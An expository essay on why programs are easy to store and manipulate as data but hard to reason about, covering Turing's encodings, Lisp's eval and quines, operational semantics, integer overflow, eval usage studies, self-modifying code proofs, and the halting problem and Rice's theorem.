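# Why Programs Are Easy to Store as Data and Hard to Reason About

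## What it means to store a program as data

A computer program is a finite string of symbols that specifies a computation for a machine to carry out. It can therefore be stored in a file or in memory like payrolls and photographs, and other programs can copy, search or rewrite it. Compilers, text editors and software updates all depend on this. But a machine can do all of this without being able to predict what the program will do when it runs. This problem has been known since the beginning of the theory of computing. It becomes a practical concern with software that changes its own code, because a person or another program has to judge whether the changed version will still work as intended.

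The input of a program is the data it receives from outside, such as a number, a file or a keystroke. An interpreter is a program that takes the text of another program and an input for it, and carries out the instructions one at a time. The syntax of a program is its symbols and how they are arranged. Its semantics is what it does on each possible input, so a single run shows the semantics for only one input.

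Take a function that adds one to a number. As text it might read `f(x) = x + 1`. Before an interpreter can do anything with that line, it has to work out which symbol belongs to which, and the usual result is a syntax tree, with the operation above the things it operates on:

```
    +
   / \
  x   1
```

A processor needs numbers instead. Imagine a simple machine whose memory consists of four-digit words. In an instruction, the first two digits name an operation and the last two a location in memory. Let 01 stand for "load", 02 for "add" and 03 for "store", and put x in location 20 and the constant 1 in location 21. The function then becomes three words:

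```
0120   load the number in location 20
0221   add the number in location 21
0322   store the result in location 22
```

The tree omits the spacing of the text, and the machine words omit the names as well. The text and the tree have exactly the same semantics. The machine words agree with them only up to x = 9998, because a four-digit word can't hold 10000, and testing a few small numbers would not reveal the difference. The word 0221 looks the same as the number 221, and it acts as an instruction only when the processor fetches it as one.

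### Programs that read programs

Before any electronic computer existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing worked out how one program can serve as the input of another. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) described machines with a finite number of internal conditions and a tape of squares, each of which can hold one symbol. At every step, the machine's condition and the symbol in front of it together determine what it prints, which way it moves and which condition it enters next. One of his examples prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, using four instructions. Under the first instruction, a machine in condition 1 on a blank square prints 0, moves right and enters condition 2. Turing wrote this as q1 S0 S1 R q2, spelled it out in letters as DADDCRDAA, and then replaced each letter with a digit to get 313325311. With a 7 after each instruction,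 the whole machine is encoded as the integer 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

Turing then gave a second integer for the same task. It encodes a program with one extra instruction, for a situation that never arises, so the machine prints the same digits. Each such integer determines at most one sequence of digits, but many integers determine the same one. The few lines that turned programs into data in 1936 thus also showed that programs can differ in syntax and have the same semantics.

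Turing's next step was the universal machine, a single fixed machine that can imitate any other from its description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes how it works. The tape has two regions, one for the instructions of the imitated machine and one for a running record of that machine's tape and condition. The universal machine marks the current condition and symbol in the latest record and compares them with the opening of each instruction until it finds a match. It then copies out a new record with the changes that the instruction prescribes, and starts again. It does all this by comparing, marking, copying and erasing letters, and it treats the instructions and the record alike. Its table contains nothing about what the imitated machine is for or what that machine will have printed after ten thousand steps, and the universal machine produces that output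 by working through those steps.

Engineers reached a similar arrangement by a more practical route. In 1946 Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann pointed out in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* that once instructions are numbers, one memory can hold both instructions and data, if the machine can tell them apart. Their example of the benefit was looking up values in a table. The program calculates where the needed values are, then writes that location into the instruction that fetches them. On the toy machine above, this would turn 0120 into, say, 0135, making the result of one computation part of the instructions for the next.

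Computers differed more than the usual account suggests in how far a program could rewrite its instructions. The historian Thomas Haigh has argued that the phrase "stored program", which he traces to an IBM team in 1949, lumps several ideas together. According to Haigh (2013), in *‘Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, the influential 1945 design for the EDVAC computer reserved one bit of every word to mark it as program or data, and a program could change only the address part of an instruction. Under that rule, 0120 could become 0135, but the 02 in 0221 could not become the code for multiplication. From the late 1950s on, Haigh says, theorists came to regard real computers as universal Turing machines and the free rewriting of instructions as their main benefit.

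### Quote, substitute, evaluate

Programs stored as machine words are awkward to rewrite because each operation appears only as a number. Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy and colleagues began to implement at MIT in 1958, makes a program's syntax tree explicit. In *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, McCarthy (1960) built the language's data from atoms, which are indivisible symbols, and lists of atoms or other lists. He also gave a rule for translating any Lisp function into such a list. In present-day notation, `(+ x 1)` is both an instruction to add one to x and a list of three items.

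A list that could be either code or data needs a marker to say which. In Lisp the marker is `quote`: the value of `(quote e)` is simply e, left unevaluated. McCarthy, in *A Micro-Manual for Lisp*, fitted the core of the language onto two journal pages in 1978, and among his examples is a function that replaces one atom by another throughout an expression. It can turn the addition into a multiplication:

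```
(subst (quote *) (quote +) (quote (+ x 1)))   gives   (* x 1)
```

When `subst` receives an atom, it returns `*` if the atom is `+` and returns the atom unchanged otherwise. When it receives a list, it applies itself to the first item and to the rest of the list, then joins the two results. Here it checks four atoms, `+`, `x`, `1` and the empty list that closes every Lisp list, and only the first matches.

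Lisp evaluates either list with `eval`, an interpreter that takes an expression and a table of variable values. (The version in the micro-manual has no arithmetic; working Lisps add it.) If the table contains x = 5 and the expression is `(+ x 1)`, `eval` reads the first item, finds its rule for `+`, evaluates the other two items to 5 and 1, and returns 6. For `(* x 1)`, it follows the rule for `*` and returns 5.

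Only `eval` contains the rules for addition and multiplication. The function that made the edit has neither, and it would make the same four comparisons to replace `+` with `banana`. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Changing `(+ x 1)` to `(* x 1)` alters the answer for every number. The same replacement in `(+ x x)` changes 10 to 25 at x = 5 but has no effect at x = 0 or x = 2, where doubling and squaring agree. A test of the second edit only at x = 2 would therefore miss the change in behavior.

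*Advantages of Lisp*, an undated course slide from UT Austin, lists programs' ability to modify themselves as one of the language's merits, and adds the word "learn" in brackets. A single call to `subst` can modify a program, but learning also requires that the new version be better at something and that some part of the system can detect the improvement. Two Lisp programs, AM and EURISKO, were serious attempts to meet these requirements. AM altered the definitions of its own mathematical concepts, and its successor EURISKO could also edit its own rules.

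Lisp came to use lists for both programs and data partly by accident. McCarthy (1979), in *History of Lisp*, recalled that he wrote `eval` on paper to show that a universal function in Lisp is shorter and easier to follow than a universal Turing machine. This required a notation for programs as data, which he devised with no thought that anyone would program in it. Then his colleague S. R. Russell noticed that `eval` would work as an interpreter and coded it by hand, and programmers kept using the notation.

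Substitution is one of several operations that take little computation at this level. Copying a program takes no more work than copying any other text of the same length, and finding every use of `+` takes one pass through the text. The most basic check of Lisp grammar also takes one pass. The checker adds one for each opening parenthesis, subtracts one for each closing parenthesis, and rejects the text if the count ever drops below zero or ends above it.

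Renaming variables is nearly as easy, but two different variables must not end up with the same name. McCarthy's 1960 paper uses the function that takes x and y and returns y² + x, which gives 19 for 3 and 4. Renaming the variables to u and v throughout leaves the function unchanged, but renaming x to y turns the body into y² + y, which no longer shows which y is which. *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine* (McCarthy, 1959) corrects a related mistake in McCarthy's early `eval`, which used `subst` to replace variables with their values. The substitution also reached inside quoted expressions, where a symbol may share a variable's name without being that variable. With x = 5, `(quote x)` should return the symbol x, but the faulty version replaced that x with 5. McCarthy fixed this with a second substitution function that skips any expression beginning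 with `quote`.

A program can avoid both traps by tracking where each name applies, which requires only the form of the surrounding code and no information about what it computes. Likewise, a machine can check whether a string of letters is a properly formed description of a Turing machine. But Turing proved in the same 1936 paper that no general process can determine whether the described machine will go on printing digits forever.

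### A program's own text

It might seem that a program faces a special difficulty with itself, as if it could read every text except its own. It does not. The micro-manual sets the reader a "difficult mathematical type exercise": find a list whose value is that same list. One solution, with line breaks added, is

```
((lambda (x) (list x (list (quote quote) x)))
 (quote (lambda (x) (list x (list (quote quote) x)))))
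```

Here `lambda (x)` introduces a function of x that has no name. The first line is such a function, and the second line is its quoted text, which it receives as x. The function builds a two-item list containing x, followed by x in quotes. That list is the whole program again. A program that outputs its own text is a quine, and it needs no access to the file that contains it.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable procedure f that accepts a program text p and an input x, there is a program e that, on every input x, does what f does when given e's own text and x. In symbols, e(x) = f(e, x). For example, if f counts the symbols in p, then e outputs its own length.

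The proof is the quine trick again:

1. For any program p, let s(p) be the text of the program "on input x, run p on the pair (p, x)". Producing s(p) from p is pure text work.
2. Let d be the program that, on the pair (p, x), computes f(s(p), x).
3. Let e be s(d). On input x, e runs d on the pair (d, x), and so computes f(s(d), x). Since s(d) is e, this is f(e, x).

In practice a program rarely needs the theorem, since it can usually open its own source file. Either way, access to the source is not what makes programs hard to reason about. A program can also interpret itself. McCarthy wrote his 1978 evaluator so that it can evaluate itself evaluating another expression.

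Access to its own text does not give a program its output in advance. Let f be the procedure "run p on x and add 1 to the result". By the theorem, there is a program e that has its own text, runs it on x and adds 1. If e returned a number, that number would be one greater than itself, so e never returns. It starts an interpreter on its own text, which starts another on the same text, and so on without end.

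### Looking inside a running program

Source text is fixed before a program runs, and the program might do better if it could also observe its own execution. In his MIT thesis proposal, *Reflexive Interpreters*, Jon Doyle (1978) argued that an interpreter written in its own language has static self-knowledge. He added that it also needs to be able to examine its current goals and activities to understand its behaviour as it runs.

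Four years later, also at MIT, Brian Cantwell Smith built 3-Lisp, a Lisp that gives a program access to the interpreter running it (Smith 1982, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*). 3-Lisp has special procedures, called reflective procedures, that receive two extra pieces of data when the program calls them. One is the environment, the table of variables and their current values. The other is the continuation, which represents what remains to be done with the result of the current step.

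Suppose a program is computing `(* (+ x 1) 2)` with x = 5 and has just reached the inner addition. The environment at that moment contains x = 5, and the continuation amounts to "multiply the result by 2 and return it". A reflective procedure called at that point could read both, change x to 7 and let the computation resume. The answer would then be 16 instead of 12.

The reflective procedure also needs an interpreter, which has its own environment and continuation. Smith wanted programs to be able to inspect these too, to any depth. He therefore defined 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below, and showed by analysis and a working implementation that a finite machine can implement this tower.

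Reflection of this kind gives a program an exact account of its present state and the power to change it, but it doesn't predict what the program will do. The environment contains the current value of x, but not the value x will have after a thousand more passes through a loop. Input that has not yet arrived is also missing from the program's state. Once the input is known, the continuation determines the rest of the run, but only as any program does, through instructions that the machine has yet to carry out. To learn what those instructions lead to, a reflective procedure must execute them or reason about them, as it would with any other program.

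The reasons for a program's design may also be missing from its structures. Smith had a working 3-Lisp within a few weeks, then spent the rest of the year explaining in plain English why it was designed that way, which he estimated was about ten times the work. He concluded that the principles that make a program coherent are often not written anywhere in it. His example was 3-Lisp's theory of what its symbols stand for. That theory was at first only tacit, because an implementation explicitly encodes only the effects of processing those symbols.

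## What a reasoner must track to know what a program does

A program's state at any moment during a run consists of the values of its variables, the contents of memory, its position in the code, and any input that has arrived but has not yet been read. Anyone who has the complete state and the rules of the language can work out the next state, and from that the one after. The sequence of states in one execution is its trace, which may end or go on forever.

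### One step at a time

An operational semantics is the set of rules that lead from one state to the next. In *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, Plotkin (2004) summed up the idea as system = program + data. In this style, a state pairs the code that remains to run with the store, a table of the variables' current values.

Each kind of statement has its own rule. For an assignment such as `x = x + 1`, the rule is to compute the right-hand side from the store, set x to the result, and drop the statement from the remaining code. The course notes *Operational Semantics* give two rules for the loop `while B do S`. If the condition B is false, the loop ends and the store doesn't change. If B is true, the remaining code becomes S followed by the whole loop again. To apply these rules, a machine needs only the form of the next statement and the store.

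One of Plotkin's examples is a program that computes a factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x. With line numbers added, it looks like this:

```
1  y = 1
2  while x != 0:
3      y = y * x
4      x = x - 1
```

Suppose it starts with x = 3 and with a leftover 5 in y. A line number can stand in for the remaining code, and the trace is then:

| Step | Next line | x | y | Effect of that line |
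|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | y becomes 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | x is not 0, so the loop begins |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | y becomes 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | x becomes 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | x is not 0, so the loop repeats |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | y becomes 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | x becomes 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | x is not 0, so the loop repeats |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | y stays 6 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 | x becomes 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | x is 0, so the loop ends |
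| 11 | none | 0 | 6 | |

To predict the result, a reasoner must track which line runs next as well as the values of x and y. At step 3, x and y are both 3 and line 4 runs next, which leads to the answer 6. If line 3 ran next instead, the machine would multiply by 3 a second time and end with 18.

Anyone tracing a program must choose how much counts as one step. Plotkin evaluates (1 + (2 + 3)) + (4 + 5) in 13 steps on a machine that moves numbers and symbols between stacks, and then in four steps under rules that treat each addition as a single step. Both give 15. Larger steps shorten the trace but hide what happens inside each step, which may include a fault.

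### Three questions about behaviour

Carrying out a run is enough to find out what happens in it. The table shows the eleven steps for x = 3. A longer run takes more steps, but carrying them out requires no insight into the program.

Knowing what can happen in any run is harder, because there are so many possible runs. If x and y are 32-bit numbers, the program has 2^64 possible starting states. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. A reasoner can reduce this number by noticing that line 1 overwrites y, so only the 2^32 starting values of x matter, about 4.3 billion. An invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop, can cover all of these in one argument. Tests with x = 3, 4 and 5 would not show what happens when x starts at -1. In that case, line 4 moves x further from 0 on every pass, and the loop never ends if the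 language has no size limit on integers.

Proving that two programs always behave alike is harder still. Plotkin calls two expressions equivalent if they give the same result from every store, so a proof of equivalence has to cover all runs of both. Evidence of a difference can also be hard to recognise. A single run in which a program deletes the wrong file proves that it can. But if one of two programs has returned 6 and the other is still running, an observer can't yet tell whether they differ, because the second may also return 6.

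A reasoner must also decide what counts as behaviour. Plotkin points out that many of a system's internal steps have no effect detectable from outside, and that a system often has several reasonable definitions of "the same behaviour". For example, the factorial program leaves x at 0, while a version that counts upwards with a separate variable would compute the same y but leave x at 3. The two are equivalent if nothing reads x afterwards.

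### What belongs in the state

Two numbers and a line number are enough for the factorial loop. Larger programs need more, starting with a record of function calls. This function adds the numbers from n down to 1:

```
def total(n):
    if n == 0: return 0
    return n + total(n - 1)
```

When `total(3)` reaches its innermost call, the name `n` has four values at once (3, 2, 1 and 0), and three additions are waiting for a result. The state must therefore include a stack of unfinished calls, each with its own variables and the place in the code it will return to.

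A reasoner also needs the language's exact rules for which code runs. Plotkin describes several possible rules for "or". Under one, the machine evaluates both sides before combining them, so the condition `x == 0 or 10 / x > 2` causes a division by zero when x is 0. Under another, the machine stops as soon as the left side is true, so the same condition is true. Which code runs can also depend on data. The line `handler(x)` calls whichever function the variable `handler` refers to at that moment, so a reasoner must know the variable's value to tell what code runs next.

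Names can also share their contents. This Python function adds an item to list a and returns the length of list b:

```
def add_and_count(a, b):
    a.append(0)
    return len(b)
```

The function returns 2 when given two separate lists of two items each, but 3 when given the same two-item list twice, although its text is the same. Batchelder's *Facts and myths about Python names and values* explains that assignment in Python never copies a value. After `tri = nums`, both names refer to one list, so an item appended through `nums` shows up in `tri`. Batchelder considers this the biggest difficulty people have with Python's names and values.

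In a language where two names can refer to the same list, the store needs two tables, one from names to locations and one from locations to contents. A function with two list parameters has two cases, since the parameters may refer to the same list or to separate lists. With ten list parameters there are 115,975 cases, and the function could behave differently in each.

### Numbers that wrap around

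Most processors and many languages do arithmetic on numbers of fixed size. A signed 32-bit integer can be at most 2,147,483,647, and in Java a larger sum wraps around to the negative end of the range. A well-known bug in binary search came from this. Binary search finds a key in a sorted array by comparing it with the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating:

```
left = 0;  right = length of items - 1
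while left <= right:
    middle = (left + right) / 2, rounded down
    if items[middle] is too small:      left = middle + 1
    else if items[middle] is too large: right = middle - 1
    else: return middle
return -(left + 1)
```

If left is 1,000,000,000 and right is 1,500,000,000, their sum should be 2,500,000,000, but in 32 bits it wraps to -1,794,967,296. Half of that is -897,483,648, and no array has an item at a negative position. Bloch (2006) reports in *Extra, Extra* that the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library had this bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The bug appears only in arrays of roughly a billion items or more.

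The same bug was in a version that Jon Bentley had tested and proved correct in his book *Programming Pearls* two decades earlier. Bentley's proof assumed that the faulty line computes the average of two numbers, as it would if integers had no size limit. One of Bloch's repairs is to compute left + (right - left) / 2, which gives 1,250,000,000 here and never exceeds right. Wraparound also makes the factorial loop end when it starts at x = -1. It stops after 4,294,967,295 passes, when x reaches 0. The answer is 0, because by then the product has at least 32 factors of 2, so its lowest 32 bits are all zero.

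In C, signed integer overflow can do more than produce a wrong number, because the language standard places no requirement on what the program does after it. This is called undefined behaviour. Bloch's first repair for C still allowed signed overflow, and he corrected it in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed out the problem. The corrected line converts both numbers to unsigned integers before adding them, and C defines how unsigned integers wrap.

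Signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so a compiler may optimize as if it never happens, even when the processor wraps on overflow. For a signed x, the compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true". If it instead leaves the addition to a processor that wraps, the test is false for the largest possible x. Two correct compilers, or one compiler at two settings, can therefore turn the same C program into machine code with different results, and a reasoner who has only the source text can't tell which result will appear.

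### Other threads and the outside world

Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of steps that share memory and take turns in an order the program doesn't control. Suppose n is 0 and two threads each execute `n = n + 1`. If an increment is a single step, there are two possible orders, and n ends at 2 in both. On a real machine, an increment may be three steps: read n, add 1, and write the result back. Two threads of three steps each can interleave in 20 ways. One thread finishes before the other starts in only two of these. In the other 18, both threads read 0 and both write 1, so n ends at 1. A semantics that treats an increment as a single step would not include this fault.

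The number of interleavings grows fast. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in more than 5.5 trillion. Testing can cover few of these, and the scheduler on the tester's machine may never produce the harmful one. Bloch remarks that being certain about a concurrent program would require testing all its internal states, which he regards as impossible in practice. Even a complete list of interleavings can miss some behaviors, since many processors let one thread see another's writes out of order.

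A program's behavior can depend on things outside it, such as clocks, files and networks. Plotkin sets an exercise on what he calls the "awful expression" `time`, which returns the correct time. Without it, comparing an expression with itself always gives "true" if the evaluation finishes. But `time = time` can be false, because the clock may tick between the two readings. Similarly, a program can check that a file exists and then fail to open it, because another program deleted it in between. A call to a library function such as `sort(a)` also runs code that the reasoner may not have, or that an update may have replaced. In each case, the reasoner can't determine the next state from the program's own state alone, and has to consider a set of possible next states.

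Two programs can return the same results and still differ enormously in how much time and memory they use. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, starting from 0 and 1. A function that follows this definition literally, by calling itself twice, makes about 40.7 billion calls to compute the number at position 50. A loop that remembers the last two numbers needs about fifty additions. To reason about time and memory, one has to add them to the state, and another of Plotkin's exercises suggests extra components that measure them. They can also affect the result, because a program that runs out of memory doesn't return one.

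### Small edits and large rewrites

Because of these dependencies, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Changing one line can alter values that the program uses elsewhere, possibly in another file.

Changing `<=` to `<` in the binary search above removes one character, but the function then fails to find 7 in an array whose only item is 7. Left and right are both 0, so the loop never begins and the function returns -1. A negative result means that the key is absent and encodes where it belongs, here position 0, so a caller that maintains a sorted list of customer numbers would insert a second 7. A billing routine that later goes through the list would charge customer 7 twice, even though the routine is correct and no line near the edit mentions billing.

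A rewrite can also change nearly every line of a program without changing its results. Suppose a programmer replaces the binary search with a scan from the first item to the last, keeping the convention for absent keys. The two versions return the same results on any sorted array of up to about a billion items with no repeats. If items repeat, they may return different positions. The scan avoids the midpoint bug, but on a billion items it may need a billion passes through its loop, while binary search needs at most 30. Whether the rewrite changed the program's behaviour depends on which arrays the program will be given and whether its running time matters.

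### Code that arrives as a string

In all these examples the code stays fixed while the data changes. In a language that lets programs handle code as data, the code can change too. JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, has a function called `eval` that runs a string of text as code. A program can build that string while running or receive it over the network.

*The Eval that Men Do* (Richards, Hammer and colleagues, 2011) describes a script on the German news site heute.de that detected the visitor's version of the Flash plugin. The script set ten variables, named `flash2Installed` to `flash11Installed`. A loop then built each name from "flash", a number and "Installed", and used `eval` to read the variable. A search of the text for `flash7Installed` would find the line that sets the variable but no line that reads it, and a programmer who deleted that line as useless would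 break the script. Finding every use of a name takes one pass through an ordinary program, but here it requires knowing which strings the program can build.

Richards and colleagues suggest replacing the whole script with one line that stores the version number directly. This is not quite equivalent, because the original loop stops at version 10 and so never reports version 11, while the one-line replacement does.

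A tool that analyses a program before it runs has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The string given to `eval` could change any variable within its reach, or redefine a built-in object such as `Array`. Wherever a sound analysis (one that never declares a program free of a fault it has) can't determine the string, it must allow for all these changes. It can then rule out very little about the rest of the run, so it raises many false alarms. `eval` also prevents some compiler optimisations. WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, could normally compile the use of a global variable into an access to a fixed location. In a function that contained `eval`, it had to look up the variable by name each time, because `eval` might have created a new variable with the same name.

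Researchers who built tools for JavaScript had often ignored `eval`, or assumed that programs rarely used it or used it only to read in data. Richards and colleagues checked this by recording what popular websites actually did, with a modified WebKit that logged each string passed to `eval` and the operations that followed. They collected three sets of traces in March 2011:

- They used the 100 most popular sites by hand for one to five minutes each, and logged into accounts where a typical visitor would.
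- They loaded the 10,000 most popular sites automatically and recorded the first 30 seconds.
- They loaded the same 10,000 sites again while a script clicked at random, once a second.

The traces contained 550,358 calls to `eval`, with 337 MB of text in total. Of the top 100 sites, 82% used `eval`, and 50% of the 10,000 sites used it just while loading. A later chart in the paper, which compares `eval` with other ways of creating code, gives only 23% for the 10,000 sites, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At most 37% of the strings were in JSON, a standard notation for data, or close variants of it, so the assumption that `eval` is mostly used to read in data was wrong.

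The median string led to four recorded operations, though the largest led to about 1.4 million. Only 7 to 8% of the calls changed global variables. Of some 28,000 places in the code that called `eval`, all but 399 each received strings of only one general pattern. On the websites that the team used by hand, 76% of the strings fit patterns for which JavaScript has a less powerful substitute. Richards and colleagues had hoped to show that programmers could do without `eval` altogether, but concluded that some uses, such as generating code, still needed it.

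These figures describe what the sites did on particular visits. They are good evidence about typical use, but a string that was harmless in March 2011 could be different on the next visit, and a sound analysis has to allow for that. The regular patterns are more directly useful to programmers who can change the code. *Eval begone!* followed up the study with a tool that helps programmers replace unnecessary calls, and used it to remove `eval` from a real website. The problem also exists outside the web. *What We Eval in the Shadows* (Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,296,059 calls to `eval` from 15,401 packages for R, a language for statistics, and found the use of `eval` more pervasive than in the JavaScript studies, and arguably more dangerous.

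### Instructions that overwrite instructions

A program that calls `eval` adds new code while it runs, but its original text usually stays in place. Machine code can also overwrite its own instructions, so the state a reasoner tracks must include the current content of every instruction that might change.

Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, worked out what this means for a simple model, in which a program is a flowchart of operations and tests, and some instructions can replace others. Take a program with two instructions:

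```
1  print A, then go to 2
2  change instruction 1 to "print B", then go to 1
```

It prints A once and then B forever. Instruction 1 exists in two versions, and a fixed program can do the same job by containing both from the start, one that prints A once and one that then prints B repeatedly. Reiter proved that this always works in his model. His method follows every path through the flowchart, tracks the current content of the instructions, and makes a new copy of an instruction whenever a path reaches it in a new state. The copying must stop because there are only finitely many states.

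A fixed flowchart can therefore do anything this kind of self-modifying program can, but it may be far larger. If twenty instructions have two possible versions each, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and the method may need that many copies of each remaining instruction.

The result also depends on the program staying within a fixed set of possible instructions. Reiter gives an example of a program that adds a copy of operation A to its own code each time a certain test succeeds. When the test fails, the program runs all the copies. The number of A's matches the number of tests, however many there were, and no fixed flowchart of the kind Reiter uses can keep such a count. An ordinary program can do it with a counter, and Reiter notes that no form of self-modification enlarges the class of functions that programs can compute.

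Analysers of real machine code usually start from a control-flow graph, a map of which instruction can follow which. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* points out that this map is not available for self-modifying programs. The analyser it describes extracts facts about memory safety without the map, and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its developers tried it on several self-modifying programs that Cai and colleagues published in 2007.

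Cai and colleagues had used those programs to demonstrate a method of proof. In Hoare logic, the usual style of proof, each piece of code comes with a condition that must hold before it runs and another that will hold afterwards. Earlier versions assumed that the code in memory never changes. The 2007 method instead treats instructions like any other data in memory, so the condition before a piece of code also specifies which instructions are there.

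For example, suppose the toy machine's three instructions for adding one to a number are in locations 10 to 12. To prove that they compute x + 1, a reasoner must now assume that these locations contain 0120, 0221 and 0322, and that location 21 contains the constant 1. A write to location 11 would make this assumption false, but a write to location 40 would not. The method uses separation logic, a set of rules for statements about separate regions of memory, to show that what was proved about one region still holds after running code that accesses only other regions. Without such rules, the reasoner would have to recheck all the code after every write. Cai and colleagues proved the method sound with the proof assistant Coq and applied it to examples that run on ordinary x86 processors.

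Even tracking all of memory may not be enough. A just-in-time compiler produces machine instructions while it runs and then jumps to them. Myreen proved such a compiler correct in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, using a semantics that includes the processor's instruction cache, a small, fast memory for copies of instructions. After a program overwrites an instruction, the cache may still contain the old version, so the state has to record both versions.

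Buzzetti (June 2026) wrote in *Smocq* that there were still few ways to prove self-modifying programs safe, although security-critical software relies on such programs. One example is hot patchers, which repair other programs without stopping them. Buzzetti presents a system for machine-checked proofs about real code that changes its own instructions, or even parts of them, and describes it as the first to handle arbitrary properties of such code. The paper's detailed example is a toy program, and its proof for a realistic hot patcher is so far a sketch.

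## Why no general method can decide what programs do

The proofs about self-modifying code in the last section each cover particular programs, and people had to work out the arguments. A general method would take the text of any program and a question about its behaviour, and return the right answer in finite time. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. For example, it is decidable whether a text has balanced parentheses. But a half-page proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

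### The diagonal argument

Turing's 1936 proof was about machines that print digits forever. The usual version today is about whether a program halts, meaning it finishes after a finite number of steps.

Suppose someone offers a program H that takes a program text p and an input x. H always finishes, and it returns "halts" if p halts on x and "runs forever" if it doesn't. Program text is data, so p can also serve as the input x. This makes it possible to write another program, D:

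```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) = "halts":  loop forever
    else:                  stop
```

D uses H to find out what p does when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Now give D its own text:

1. If H(D, D) returns "halts", D loops forever, so H is wrong.
2. If H(D, D) returns "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong again.

H can return only these two answers, so no program fits the description of H.

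The argument gets its name from a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text that could serve as input. The entries here are made up:

| | text of P1 | text of P2 | text of P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **halts** | runs forever | halts |
| P2 | halts | **halts** | runs forever |
| P3 | runs forever | halts | **runs forever** |
| D | runs forever | runs forever | halts |

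D reverses every entry on the diagonal, so it differs from P1 in the first column, from P2 in the second, and so on through the list. Since the list contains every program, D is not a program. But D would be a program if H were one, so H is not a program either.

The same construction produces a counterexample to any candidate for H. Suppose a candidate runs p on x for a million steps and returns "runs forever" if p hasn't finished by then. The D built from this candidate spends more than a million steps inside H before it does anything else. H reaches its limit and returns "runs forever", and D then stops. Raising the limit to a trillion steps only changes which D is the counterexample. A candidate that runs p until it stops, with no limit, is never wrong, but it returns nothing when p runs forever.

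If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that it does, but no procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. It is even harder to determine whether two programs accept the same inputs. *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a set of lecture slides from Wellesley College, shows that no procedure can confirm every case in which they do, and none can confirm every case in which they don't.

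### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that almost every question about what programs compute is undecidable, like halting. His theorem is about semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, so two programs with the same behaviour always share them. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs.

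The course notes *Rice's theorem* state this limit in terms of functions. For any set of computable functions other than the empty set and the set of all computable functions, no algorithm can always determine from a program's text whether the function it computes is in the set. A function here has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever.

The proof shows that a decider for such a property would also decide halting. Let S be a non-trivial semantic property, and suppose some program decides it. Let Forever be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that Forever lacks S. (If it has S, use "lacks S" as the property instead, since a decider for one is a decider for the other with its answers swapped.) Because S is non-trivial, some program Q has it. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x:

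1. Write the text of a new program N: "on input y, run p on x and ignore the result, then run Q on y".
2. Apply the decider for S to the text of N.

If p halts on x, N computes exactly what Q computes, only later, so N has S. If p runs forever on x, N never reaches Q, so it runs forever on every input, like Forever, and lacks S. We could therefore use the decider's answer about N to determine whether p halts on x. No program can do that for every p and x, so the decider can't exist. We never have to run N, because step 1 only joins pieces of text.

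For example, the property could be "returns 0 on input 0". Q can then be a program that just returns 0, and N becomes "run p on x, then return 0". N returns 0 on input 0 exactly when p halts on x.

### Which properties the theorem covers

Both conditions in the theorem matter, and it's easy to misjudge which properties meet them:

| Property | Semantic? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a loop | no | yes, from the syntax tree |
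| Returns 0 on input 0 | yes | no |
| Halts on every input | yes | no |
| Halts within 100 steps on input 0 | no | yes, by running it for 100 steps |
| Computes some computable function | yes, but trivial | yes, the answer is always yes |

Whether a program contains a loop is a property of its syntax. A program that computes x + 1 still does so if a loop that never executes is added before `return x + 1`. But whether any run of a program will reach a given loop is undecidable.

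"Halts within 100 steps" isn't semantic either, because two programs can both compute x + 1, one immediately and the other after a thousand idle steps. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and an algorithm can decide the property by running the program for 100 steps. An algorithm can even decide "halts within 100 steps on every input", although there are infinitely many inputs. A Turing machine can read at most 100 squares of its tape in 100 steps, so testing all inputs of up to 100 symbols is enough.

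People sometimes state the theorem too broadly. Wellesley College's slides define it correctly but then conclude that any non-trivial property of a program is undecidable, which the loop example disproves. One of their examples is whether a program gives a local variable a value before using it. That question is undecidable, but it isn't about the function the program computes, so proving it undecidable takes a further argument.

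### Properties of how a program computes

*A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) extends the theorem to many properties of this kind, including running time and the relations between variables during a run. The aspect of behaviour being studied must meet two conditions. An algorithm must be able to write a program that computes a value and then runs another program on it, without changing that aspect of the second program's behaviour. There must also be an interpreter that can run any program without changing that aspect of its behaviour.

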